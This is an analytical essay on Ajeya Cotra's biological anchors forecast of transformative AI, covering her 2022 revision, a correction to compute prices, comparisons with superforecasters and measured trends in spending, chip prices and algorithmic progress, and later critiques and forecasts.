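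For 2050, the same calculation gives only 1.5. Cotra mostly moved probability from later decades to nearer ones, and became only a little more confident that TAI would come by mid-century. Her cumulative probability rises from 10% to 60% between about 2032 and 2064 in the 2020 forecast, and between about 2026 and 2050 in the 2022 forecast.

Forecasters normally estimate a likelihood ratio from an observation and use it to calculate a new probability. Cotra instead chose her old and new probabilities by judgment, then calculated how strong the evidence must have been to justify the change. The resulting ratio of 3.05 therefore measures how far she changed her mind, and is not a separate reason for anyone else to do the same. It also includes what she calls "logical updates", conclusions she reached by thinking, which do not test her forecast against observations.

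### Four changes that came from thinking

Cotra's most important update was to reduce the capabilities she thought TAI required. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for a system to automate most AI research and engineering work, because it would soon help build more capable systems that automate the rest of science.

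She illustrates this with a deliberately simple example. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, and AI developers suddenly made the field ten times as fast, they would need only one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them, and she thought AI research would be unusually easy to automate. Code is plentiful, in public and inside companies, and a program shows much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking behind the experiment. Machines could also try many small changes to a network's design and keep the ones that work.

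One reader objected that a shortage of researchers may not be what holds AI research back. The largest experiments need enormous amounts of compute, and automated researchers would have to wait for it just as people do. If half of the ten years went on waiting for experiments, making everything else ten times as fast would reduce the total to five and a half years, not one. Another reader granted that automated search would find small improvements but doubted that these would add up to explosive progress. Both objections concern whether a system that only meets Cotra's lower bar could bring about TAI. She lowered that bar but kept her definition of TAI's effect on the economy, so if the bar is now too low, part of her update applies to something with a smaller effect than TAI.

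The second change follows from the first. Cotra's 2020 estimate of the effective horizon length, with a median of several subjective hours, was based largely on the need for compute-intensive meta-learning. By 2022 she had seen little sign that such training was starting to take less compute, but she had decided that the first transformative systems might not need it. A model that speeds up AI research could learn inefficiently from a huge supply of code and stay close to the kind of work it was trained on. Models that learn efficiently would come later, with its help.

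She then added a new anchor for the compute requirement, which she calls "GPT-N". It is roughly the compute needed to train a GPT-style language model about the size of a brain. The typical horizon in her short-horizon anchor was 32 seconds, while a language model's is about one second, so the new anchor needs about 1/32 of the compute. At the growth rates of the worked example, that makes the compute affordable about four years earlier. Cotra allows for other kinds of training besides text prediction, as long as they use far less data than the main run.

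The fourth change was to the inputs. In 2020 Cotra had extended past trends in hardware, algorithms and spending without asking what drove them. She now wanted a model in which progress depends on investment in research. Profitable AI products would then attract money, and chips and algorithms would improve faster than the old trends. Early AI systems might also do some of the research themselves. Tom Davidson, whose research on this point Cotra credits, published a full version of such a model in 2023. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that Davidson kept Cotra's training requirements, let research spending grow, and got a median of 2043. This one change moved the median by about as much as Cotra's whole revision did.

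### An error in the price of compute

Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The figure in her 2020 model, 10^17 FLOP, was based on a chip that was already going out of date, and the next one offered about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar. She had used public rental prices, but large companies paid about 2.5 times less. She had also assumed that developers used a third of a chip's theoretical speed, when half was becoming realistic, which adds a factor of 1.5. Together, these corrections raise her estimate of computation per dollar by a factor of about 9.4.

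Cotra did not change the later rate of improvement, since a doubling every 2.5 years seemed to have roughly held. A single jump of nearly tenfold equals a little over three doublings of effective compute, or just under three years in the worked example. Outsiders can check this part of the revision most easily, because they can look up chip prices. Testing only the growth rates of the inputs would miss an error like this, since the forecast rate could be right even if the starting level was wrong by a factor of nearly ten.

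### What Cotra had observed

Two of Cotra's reasons for an earlier date came from events. The first was that deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, had kept improving with scale. The 2020 model gave an 80% chance that the methods of that year would produce TAI with some large but not astronomical amount of compute. Cotra treats the two further years of improvement as a modest gain in confidence in that premise, which seems right. Suppose that, if the premise were false, the methods would have had a one-in-five chance of visibly failing within two years. Seeing no such failure would raise the 80% to only about 83%.

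The second was fast progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had arranged for forecasters to predict the best scores on four of them in June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected 12.7% and the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. The best score on a video-recognition benchmark was slightly above the forecast, and the best score on a benchmark for resistance to deliberately misleading images was below it.

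These results count against the forecasters more than they test Cotra's model. The model gave no probability for a score on MATH, so there is no likelihood ratio to calculate. Cotra counted the results as some reason to expect TAI sooner but could not tell how much. A reader pointed out that both large surprises came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with massive compute. That fits her emphasis on compute, but it fits a high compute requirement for TAI as well as a low one.

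Other observations pointed to a later date. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that large models need more training data than Cotra's formula had assumed. She was also somewhat surprised that language models had found so few profitable uses. The uses she had in mind were assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools more popular than Codex, OpenAI's programming model, seemed to be. She thought that either the models were less impressive than they looked or turning an able model into a useful product was harder than she had believed. One reader suggested that large companies were holding their models back for fear of a scandal. Demand was no longer weak after ChatGPT came out a few months later.

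Cotra thought the reasons for a later date were much weaker than those for an earlier one. But the observations alone were mixed, and none of the model's predictions had clearly failed. She wrote that her updates came mostly from thinking and talking to people rather than from "events in the world".

Cotra's list contains no measurement of faster-than-expected gains in algorithmic efficiency, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the 2022 update incorporated such gains as well as progress in scaling. Such a measurement would have made the revision a case of data correcting the model. A reader did ask Cotra whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested it doubled every year. The revision changed that rate only indirectly, by allowing research to speed up as investment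 grew.

### Whether the model can absorb anything

An unfriendly reader could conclude from this history that the model can be made to fit any date. Cotra lowered the bar, added an anchor and changed the growth rule, and the median moved by ten years even though no prediction had failed. Other people have moved it further. Alexander's changes to the settings produced 2065, while a user of Cotra's spreadsheet who set every value to what he thought most accurate got a median of about 2030. A critic asked this user why, if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050, he did not admit that the intuition came first. He answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

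All four of Cotra's conceptual changes and her price correction pointed to an earlier date. A forecaster who expects further thought to bring the date closer should move it immediately, so later corrections should go in both directions. Five independent corrections, each equally likely to go either way, would all point earlier one time in 32. Cotra's pattern is less striking than that because her corrections were not independent: the lower bar made short horizons and the GPT-N anchor seem more plausible. It still suggests that the 2020 forecast was biased toward later dates, or that she mainly looked for mistakes in one direction.

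Cotra named pressures on her forecast in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier reasoning look bad, which gave her a motive to change her forecast slowly. The other pressures favored earlier dates. Most of her friends and colleagues expected TAI soon. She constantly heard that her dates were too late and very seldom that they were too early, although she thought almost everyone outside her circle would have said they were too early. Her career choice looked better if TAI was near, and she spent more time imagining fast futures than slow ones.

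A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's retrospective took this further, suspecting that social pressure had largely determined the forecast in both years. Alexander doubted it because Cotra had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress at the time, and so had little room to choose another value. The commenter replied that the 2022 list shows how many other settings a reasonable person could have changed. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that there was room for bias.

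A more favorable reading is that Cotra's model divides a vague question into parts that people can check for mistakes. The price correction supports this reading, because she named the three factors, anyone can dispute them, and their effect on the date follows by arithmetic. The lower bar is harder to defend this way, since no data from 2022 could show whether automating AI research would be enough. Readers can easily see what she changed, but they would need measurements to confirm that she was right, and most of the ten-year shift had none to support it.

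The revision made the forecast easier to test in one respect. In 2022 Cotra predicted that coding models that learn inefficiently would greatly accelerate AI research before any system learned new skills as efficiently as people do. It would count against this prediction if efficient learners appeared first, or if coding models became excellent without changing the pace of research. She also expected coding models to take over a growing share of a researcher's work, perhaps quickly, rather than in a sudden jump after a long quiet period. She put about a 15% probability on TAI costing less than $10 billion to train, and a similar probability on it coming from a company worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology firms.

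### The shape of the new distribution

Several readers noticed that the new probabilities rise and fall oddly when spread over the years between them.

| Period | Probability that TAI arrives | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10% | about 2.5% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15% | 3.8% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10% | 1% |

The dip in the late 2020s has no obvious cause. One reader proposed 5% by 2026 instead of 10%, and another suggested moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a little high, but added that such intuitions could change from day to day.

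Cotra defended the steep fall in the yearly chance of TAI after 2040. She argued that spending on training was growing fast because it had started from a low level, and that each year of this growth brought a good chance of crossing the threshold. By the 2040s or 2050s the largest runs would cost tens of billions of dollars, growth would be harder to sustain, and the yearly chance would drop. The reader who had raised the point accepted this but replied that Cotra could not know the slowdown would come right around 2040, and that averaging over the possible dates would give a smoother curve. On her numbers, someone who reached 2040 without TAI should give it only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade, which the reader found far too low.

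It is hard to tell which forecast is better by waiting to see when TAI arrives. If 2026 ends without TAI, that favours the 2020 forecast over the 2022 one by a likelihood ratio of at most 1.1, because the 2022 forecast also gave that outcome a 90% probability. If there is still no TAI in 2036, the ratio will be 1.3, because the 2020 forecast gave that outcome 85% and the 2022 forecast gave it 65%. TAI by 2036 would favour the 2022 forecast by a ratio of 2.3.

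### Her later forecasts

Cotra's forecast kept moving earlier after the revision. In a later exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she put the 25th percentile at about 2028 and the median at 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model had given about a 5% chance that TAI would be affordable by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032, so her probabilities had risen roughly fivefold, and her odds at the new median had risen by a factor of eight to ten. Part of that increase reflects the milestone they were discussing, which was easier to reach than TAI as defined in 2020.

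The only date attributed to Cotra in 2026 is second-hand. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an online summary of another forecaster's views, reports that she expects "AI Research Parity" in early 2030. This seems to mean the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, she saw a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will be as different from today's as today's is from the hunter-gatherer era. That is close to the original idea of TAI, but she gave no probability, so it can't be compared with the 50% she gave in 2020 or the 60% she gave in 2022.

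In 2026 Cotra wrote about shorter-range predictions. She now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. One of its measures is a system's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. It is unrelated to the effective horizon length in the 2020 model, which concerns training. In January 2026 the longest time horizon for software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours.

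Cotra (2026) gave up that forecast in early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had just estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, but the model had at least once solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks, each of which would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She thought she had been wrong to rely on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, drawn from the record since 2019. The 2025 trend alone, a doubling every three and a half months, would have given a forecast of 54 hours.

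She also expected rapid progress because most large software projects consist of many shorter tasks rather than a single year-long one. Systems that reliably handle two weeks of work might therefore be able to complete much longer projects by dividing them up, with some agents managing others. She doubts this will work completely, because planning a clean division of a six-month project could itself take two months.

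In January Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Some forecasters told her that 10% seemed high, but by March she again thought it was about right, and she considered full automation much more likely within three to five years. In 2022 she had given the same 10% chance to TAI by 2026, with four years left. Giving 10% with less than a year left implies a much higher chance per month.

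Her errors have gone in both directions. In her predictions for 2025, she overestimated scores on most benchmarks and badly underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, predicting about $17 billion a year when it was about $30 billion. In 2022 she had been surprised by how little people were paying for language models. The March 2026 revision differs from the 2022 one mainly in its basis. It cites no brain estimate or compute requirement, and it came after a measurement undermined her previous forecast within six weeks of her making it.

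## Forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms against measured trends

Cotra's forecasts of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress are now six years old, which is old enough to compare them with data. The comparison is more informative with a rival set of forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other 89 were experts on subjects related to the threats. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, picked out three tournament questions that resemble Cotra's inputs, each answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters.

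| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by end of 2024 | about $490 million in 2025 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years from 2025 | 8.4 years | 6 to 7 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8×10^18 in 2025 | 7×10^17 in 2024 | 10^18 to 4×10^18 |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
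| Compute needs halve every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | about 7.5 months |

Cotra's FLOP-per-dollar figure dates from 2022, after she had corrected a nearly tenfold error. Her 2020 model had 4×10^17 for the same year.

### Spending on the largest run

Training costs exceeded the superforecasters' $35 million almost at once. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to $50 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million on Grok 4, released in 2025. Cotra's forecast for that year was about double this estimate, while the superforecasters' forecast, which was for 2024, was about a fourteenth of it. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, so a comparable figure for 2024 would be $140 million, four times what the superforecasters expected.

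The superforecasters' longer-range forecasts did worse. Their median for 2030 was about $100 million, and they gave only a 5% chance to anything above $250 million. Grok 4 cost nearly twice that in 2025. Cotra's conservative forecast was already $300 million for 2025, so she must have thought it very likely that some run would pass $250 million by 2030. That gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 20 in her favour on this input, which is strong evidence that she understood AI companies' willingness to spend better than the superforecasters did.

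The forecasters' written reasons help explain the miss. Those who gave low numbers multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while those who gave high numbers started from company budgets or past megaprojects, as Cotra had. One team observed that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Others expected a shortage of text to keep language models small, or pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. The experts began well above the superforecasters but were persuaded to lower their forecasts after discussion, which made them less accurate on this question.

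Cotra's short-term spending forecasts were too early. She had thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost less than $5 million to train. However, she believed that companies had unpublished runs two to eight times as expensive as the published ones. The XPT question also counted unpublished runs, but Hadshar found no sign that the forecasters had considered them.

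It is too early to judge Cotra's forecast for the years after 2025, when she expected the doubling time of spending to lengthen from six months to about two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have passed $1 billion early in 2026, but a chart by Poleg in *The price of the frontier* shows the costliest known run still in the hundreds of millions in July 2026. Company budgets are much larger than that. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most companies also use compute for experiments and customers, so these totals don't measure the cost of a single run. They do suggest that a company could afford a billion-dollar run, as Cotra's model forecasts.

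### What a dollar buys

The XPT question was about the lowest retail price of a widely used processor, per unit of computing speed. Cotra's figure allows for the discount large companies get, which explains much of the fivefold gap. Her faster rate of improvement also includes gains specific to machine learning, such as calculating with less precise numbers, which the tournament's wording excluded.

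Some forecasters also had bad data. One team wrote that five of its eight members had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and had predicted future prices higher than those already available. This makes the tournament figure a poor alternative to Cotra's, because part of the disagreement was about past prices.

Which forecast was more accurate depends on whether one measures the best available chip or an actual training run. Epoch AI estimated that by 2023 the best chip delivered 4.2×10^18 FLOP per dollar, already above both forecasts and much closer to Cotra's. Grok 4's training run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, at roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar. That is about a quarter of Cotra's 2022 figure and only slightly above the superforecasters'. The comparison with a real run seems fairer, because Cotra's figure was meant to allow for chips running at about half their theoretical speed.

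Cotra's 2020 forecast of the largest training run in 2025 was nearly right, partly because two errors offset each other. She multiplied $1 billion by 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar to get 4×10^26 FLOP, close to the size of Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI. She had overestimated spending by a factor of two and underestimated compute per dollar by a factor of two and a half. At her corrected 2022 price, $1 billion would have bought nearly eight times as much compute as Grok 4 used.

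Since 2023, chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year, faster than the roughly 32% in Cotra's model and the 18% in the tournament's forecast. But Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one large jump are too little to confirm or refute a forecast that runs to 2100, and Cotra trusted hers only until about 2040.

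### What the tournament's inputs do to the model

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithmic progress, the input on which the tournament's question differed most from hers. The tournament asked how much more efficiently researchers could train a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by 2024 and 2030. Cotra's forecast is for TAI, a much broader target, and runs from 2025 to 2100. When Hadshar slowed the tournament's rate by a factor of 1.7, roughly the adjustment Cotra had made to her own data, the model's results barely changed.

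With the superforecasters' inputs in place of Cotra's, and her compute requirement left as it was, the model gives much later dates.

| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| XPT, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| XPT, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| XPT, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

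The aggressive and conservative rows combine the ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges. Spending growth makes the largest difference, followed by the price of compute. Because the spending forecast has already proved badly wrong, 2090 is a poor estimate of when TAI will be affordable. It is more useful for showing that the forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms can move the date by forty years with the biological assumptions unchanged.

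In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%. So they must have rejected another part of the model, either its compute requirement or its premise that enough compute leads to TAI. Their answers were also inconsistent. The survey defined TAI as world output growing more than 15% in a year, but they gave such growth a 3% chance by 2100, lower than the 3.75% they gave it by 2070.

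*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, scored the first batch of forecasts, covering the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by then. Its main AI results concern benchmarks rather than spending, prices or algorithms, but the errors are in the same direction. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

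In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, and that group medians did not clearly beat it either. This supports the way Cotra forecast prices and counts against her choice to assume slower algorithmic progress than her data showed. The institute also found no consistent link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100, so someone who forecasts the inputs for 2025 well may be no better at forecasting the end of the century.

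### Effective compute

In early 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, in which growing investment speeds up progress. He replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander drew on Crox's work for the 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. Both found that effective compute had grown much faster than expected, but their numbers differ.

| | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year |
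|---|---|---|
| Crox | about 2.5-fold | about 12-fold |
| Alexander | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The measured figures differ only in the estimate of physical compute. Crox used a direct estimate of growth in the compute of the largest training runs, four to fivefold a year, and multiplied the lower figure by threefold algorithmic progress to get 12. Alexander combined separate estimates of spending, price and training time to get 3.6-fold a year, then multiplied by about three to get 10.7. (The 3.6 in the "expected" column is a different quantity, which already includes algorithms.) Epoch AI now puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year, so the same calculation would give about 15.

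The expected figures differ because they describe different forecasts. Crox's 2.5 comes from the default settings of Davidson's online model, in which physical compute grows slightly less than twofold each year and software improves by about a quarter. Alexander's 3.6 is his summary of what Cotra and Davidson expected, with algorithmic progress at 1.3-fold a year. Over five years, 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies effective compute by about 600, and 10.7-fold annual growth multiplies it by about 140,000.

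Neither figure fits Cotra's own forecast for 2020 to 2025. To reach a $1 billion run by 2025, she assumed spending would double every six months, or quadruple every year. With FLOP per dollar and algorithms each improving 1.3-fold a year, effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year. Her forecast growth rate drops to 2.3-fold only after 2025. For the years that can already be checked, her shortfall was therefore smaller than Alexander's comparison implies, and almost all of it was in algorithms, since the largest run was about the size she expected.

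Alexander adds that Cotra and Davidson ignored the length of training runs. According to Epoch AI, developers have lengthened their largest runs about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a longer run costs more in Cotra's equation, so growth in spending already covers it. Epoch AI's numbers are consistent with this. If costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chips improve 1.49-fold, compute should grow about 5.2-fold, close to the measured fivefold growth. Run length matters more for future growth in compute. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that waits can use better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that limit in about 2027. Compute may then grow more slowly unless developers buy even more chips.

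### One study of image recognition

Cotra's low figure for algorithmic progress comes mainly from Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, halved every 16 months. They also cited linear programming, a standard method for planning and scheduling problems, where the time to solve a fixed set of problems on the same hardware had halved every 13 months for two decades. Cotra knew of one other survey, from 2013, but most of it predated deep learning. She relied on a summary by Christiano, who thought the survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

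She then lowered the rate, partly because a transformative system might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control, in which case efficiency gains in any one of them would overstate overall progress. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how much to lower it.

The study found that compute needs halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra's adjusted average was about 1.3-fold, and the measured rate is about threefold. On a logarithmic scale, roughly two-thirds of the error came from the study and one-third from Cotra's adjustment. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that her forecast would still have been far too late if she had adjusted in the other direction. The worked example partly supports him. Using the study's rate without adjustment moves the example's date from 2041 to about 2036, half of the way to the result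 with threefold gains.

Alexander attributes the slow rate in Hernandez and Brown's study to its easy target, AlexNet's performance. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the available improvements, and hard ones, where many remain. But the choice of target does not fully explain the slow rate. In December 2022 an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition found that compute needs halved every nine months, compared with the 16 months Hernandez and Brown had found in the same field. Their study used six networks and a single target, which was too little data for an input that affects the forecast date so much.

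By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had objected that Cotra used single fixed values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, with two more years of data. A probability distribution over the growth rates would have widened the forecast, given early dates more weight and made the model easier to score. Because Cotra put no probability on threefold progress, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for it.

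### What "threefold a year" measures

The corrected figure also has problems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three estimates that almost agree. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that progress is about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold.

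This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the estimates measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) used the prices companies charge for running a model, and found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. It then looked only at openly available models, to remove the effect of competition on profit margins, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining gain, about threefold a year, is in the efficiency of running models, while Cotra's equation uses the efficiency of training them. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which can increase the training compute.

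The rate also depends heavily on the period and the task. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the main phase in which a language model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including the later training that prepares a model for particular tasks. This essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, so it measures how quickly developers can match abilities that already exist.

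A critic thought this overstated the gains, because newer models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks and may have seen some of the questions, but also thought threefold was too low for this kind of catching up. Ho has suggested informally that progress in pre-training alone may recently have been somewhat slower than threefold, but that better algorithms did more than extra compute to improve models over the previous two years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published estimates for pre-training, which come to several-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data as well as better algorithms, so its category is broader than what Hernandez and Brown measured by retraining networks on a fixed set of photographs.

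Cotra's model also assumes that efficiency gains on tasks AI can already do will reduce the compute needed for TAI. Measured gains could understate or overstate that reduction. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, beat older designs at today's scale but do worse at small scale, so experiments on small models can miss part of the gain. Other improvements, such as careful tuning of the training settings, may help one family of models but not the next. There is strong evidence that Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold was too slow for language models, but it does not establish the right rate for TAI.

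### The worked example with faster algorithms

In the worked example, the requirement was 10^33 FLOP and the projected date was 2041. If algorithms have instead become three times as efficient every year since 2020, with everything else unchanged, the gain by 2025 is 3^5, or 243-fold, rather than fourfold. The billion-dollar run of 4×10^26 FLOP is then equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is short of the requirement by a factor of about 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings.

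Algorithms now contribute 1.58 doublings a year, and spending and FLOP per dollar contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 2.4. The 13 doublings required take about five and a half years, ending around the start of 2031. The run would cost about $5 billion instead of $85 billion. If physical compute also kept growing at the measured fivefold a year, the date would be 2028 and the cost about $35 billion.

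But the rerun breaks another of Cotra's assumptions. It makes algorithms more than 100,000 times as efficient in 2031 as in 2020, whereas she capped the total gain at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor. At threefold a year, the gain passed the lowest cap in 2024. With a cap of 10,000-fold, the date in this example would be about 2035, and with a cap of 1,000-fold it would be about 2039, only two years earlier than with her original rate. Moving the forecast to the early 2030s therefore requires a higher cap on algorithmic progress as well as a faster rate, and a few years of fast progress are only weak evidence about the cap.

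MIRI's estimate provides a check at the other extreme. With threefold gains until 2023 and 16-fold gains after that, the example reaches 10^33 late in 2026. By then, no AI system had raised world economic growth to anywhere near 30%. Either 10^33 is not enough, or catching up with existing models is much easier than extending the abilities of the best ones, or developers have not yet turned the compute they can afford into TAI. The second explanation seems most likely, for the same reason that modern chess algorithms look far better at some standards of play than at others.

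### A sound model with one bad number, or a failed forecast

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra got the structure of her forecast right but one important number, algorithmic progress, wrong. He says that AI progress did come mostly from compute, that better algorithms could be measured as a multiple of compute, and that spending and prices stayed near her forecasts. He finds the anchors less important than critics thought. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to what people now expect, which he finds encouraging for forecasting in general.

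He supports this by reporting that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's breakdown is less favourable to him. The corrected growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, about half of the total change. The rest came from a new guess about the compute requirement, which Crox cut from 10^36 FLOP to 2×10^32. He cut it because he judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though he called such estimates hard to ground in data. The lower requirement alone gives 2032, and the two changes together give late 2028 in his central case and a mean of about 2030.

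A published reply to Alexander rejects his verdict altogether. Its author thinks people should judge a forecast by whether it was right, and that Cotra's was bad and Yudkowsky's much better. The reply compares her method to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several guessed quantities. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is off by less than a factor of five. Fermi estimates work for the number of car dealerships, because a person can make a sensible guess at every step. They fail if nobody understands one of the quantities, and the author thinks this is true of the compute needed for a mind.

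The author also isn't reassured by anchors that cancel out. If an economist's growth forecast looked reasonable on average only because a chance of the Second Coming at one end balanced a chance of helpful aliens at the other, a government would start to doubt the middle of the forecast too. This is a fair warning about averages, but it exaggerates the case against Cotra. She included the evolution anchor as a rough upper limit on the compute needed, and a limit can be useful even if nobody expects to reach it.

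The two sides also disagree about test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. From 2024, developers got large improvements by letting models reason for longer. The reply treats this as the kind of change in method that Yudkowsky had predicted, since GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with only a modest increase in training compute. Alexander calls it a kink in the trend, too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter defended Cotra by arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Cotra's equation counts only training compute, so it will become a poorer measure of what AI can do if more of the progress comes from test-time compute.

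It is premature to treat the date as already wrong, as both verdicts do. Cotra's median was about 2050, and TAI in her sense had not arrived by the end of 2026. Alexander's test is whether a corrected model agrees with what informed people now expect, and those people could also be mistaken. A specific input did fail, clearly and within a few years. The reply is right that a good structure does not excuse a bad forecast, but Cotra's structure let people find the bad number and calculate its effect, which they could not have done with a date based on intuition.

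### The input that nobody has scored

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, had a more basic objection to the comparison with the tournament. He considers the compute requirement by far the most important input, and also the most subjective. If he replaces only Cotra's distribution for the requirement with one he finds reasonable, the median comes out at about 2030. A more extreme distribution than hers could push the date as far into the future as its proponent likes. He saw the comparison as practice for the real argument because the tournament had no question about the requirement.

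Hadshar agreed that the compute requirement is more subjective and matters more than the other inputs, but replied that those inputs still matter a lot to anyone who shares Cotra's view of the requirement, since changing them moves the median from 2050 to 2090. Another participant pointed out that even Kokotajlo's date would be later if he adopted the tournament's numbers, because they include almost no growth in spending.

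The measured trends do not help to choose between compute requirements, but they bring forward the dates when training runs can test those requirements. With threefold algorithmic progress and no cap, the worked example reaches a requirement of 10^31 FLOP in about 2028 instead of 2035, and a requirement of 10^38 FLOP in about 2038 instead of 2055.

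## Comparing animal brains with AI models of similar compute

Researchers can compare AI models with animals to test one assumption behind Cotra's estimate of how much compute TAI needs, a quantity that trends in spending and prices cannot show. Cotra assumes that how much computation a brain performs is a fair guide to the size of model that can do the same things. If so, this should hold for small brains as well as human ones. A model that performs about as much computation as a bee's brain should be roughly as good as a bee at a task they share, and researchers can check this long before anyone trains a transformative system.

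Karnofsky writes that if models are more capable than animals with brains of a similar size, Cotra has probably overestimated how large a transformative model must be, and if they are less capable, she has probably underestimated it. He puts large models from before 2020 in the range of a honeybee's brain. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was smaller than a mouse's brain, which has about a trillion synapses.

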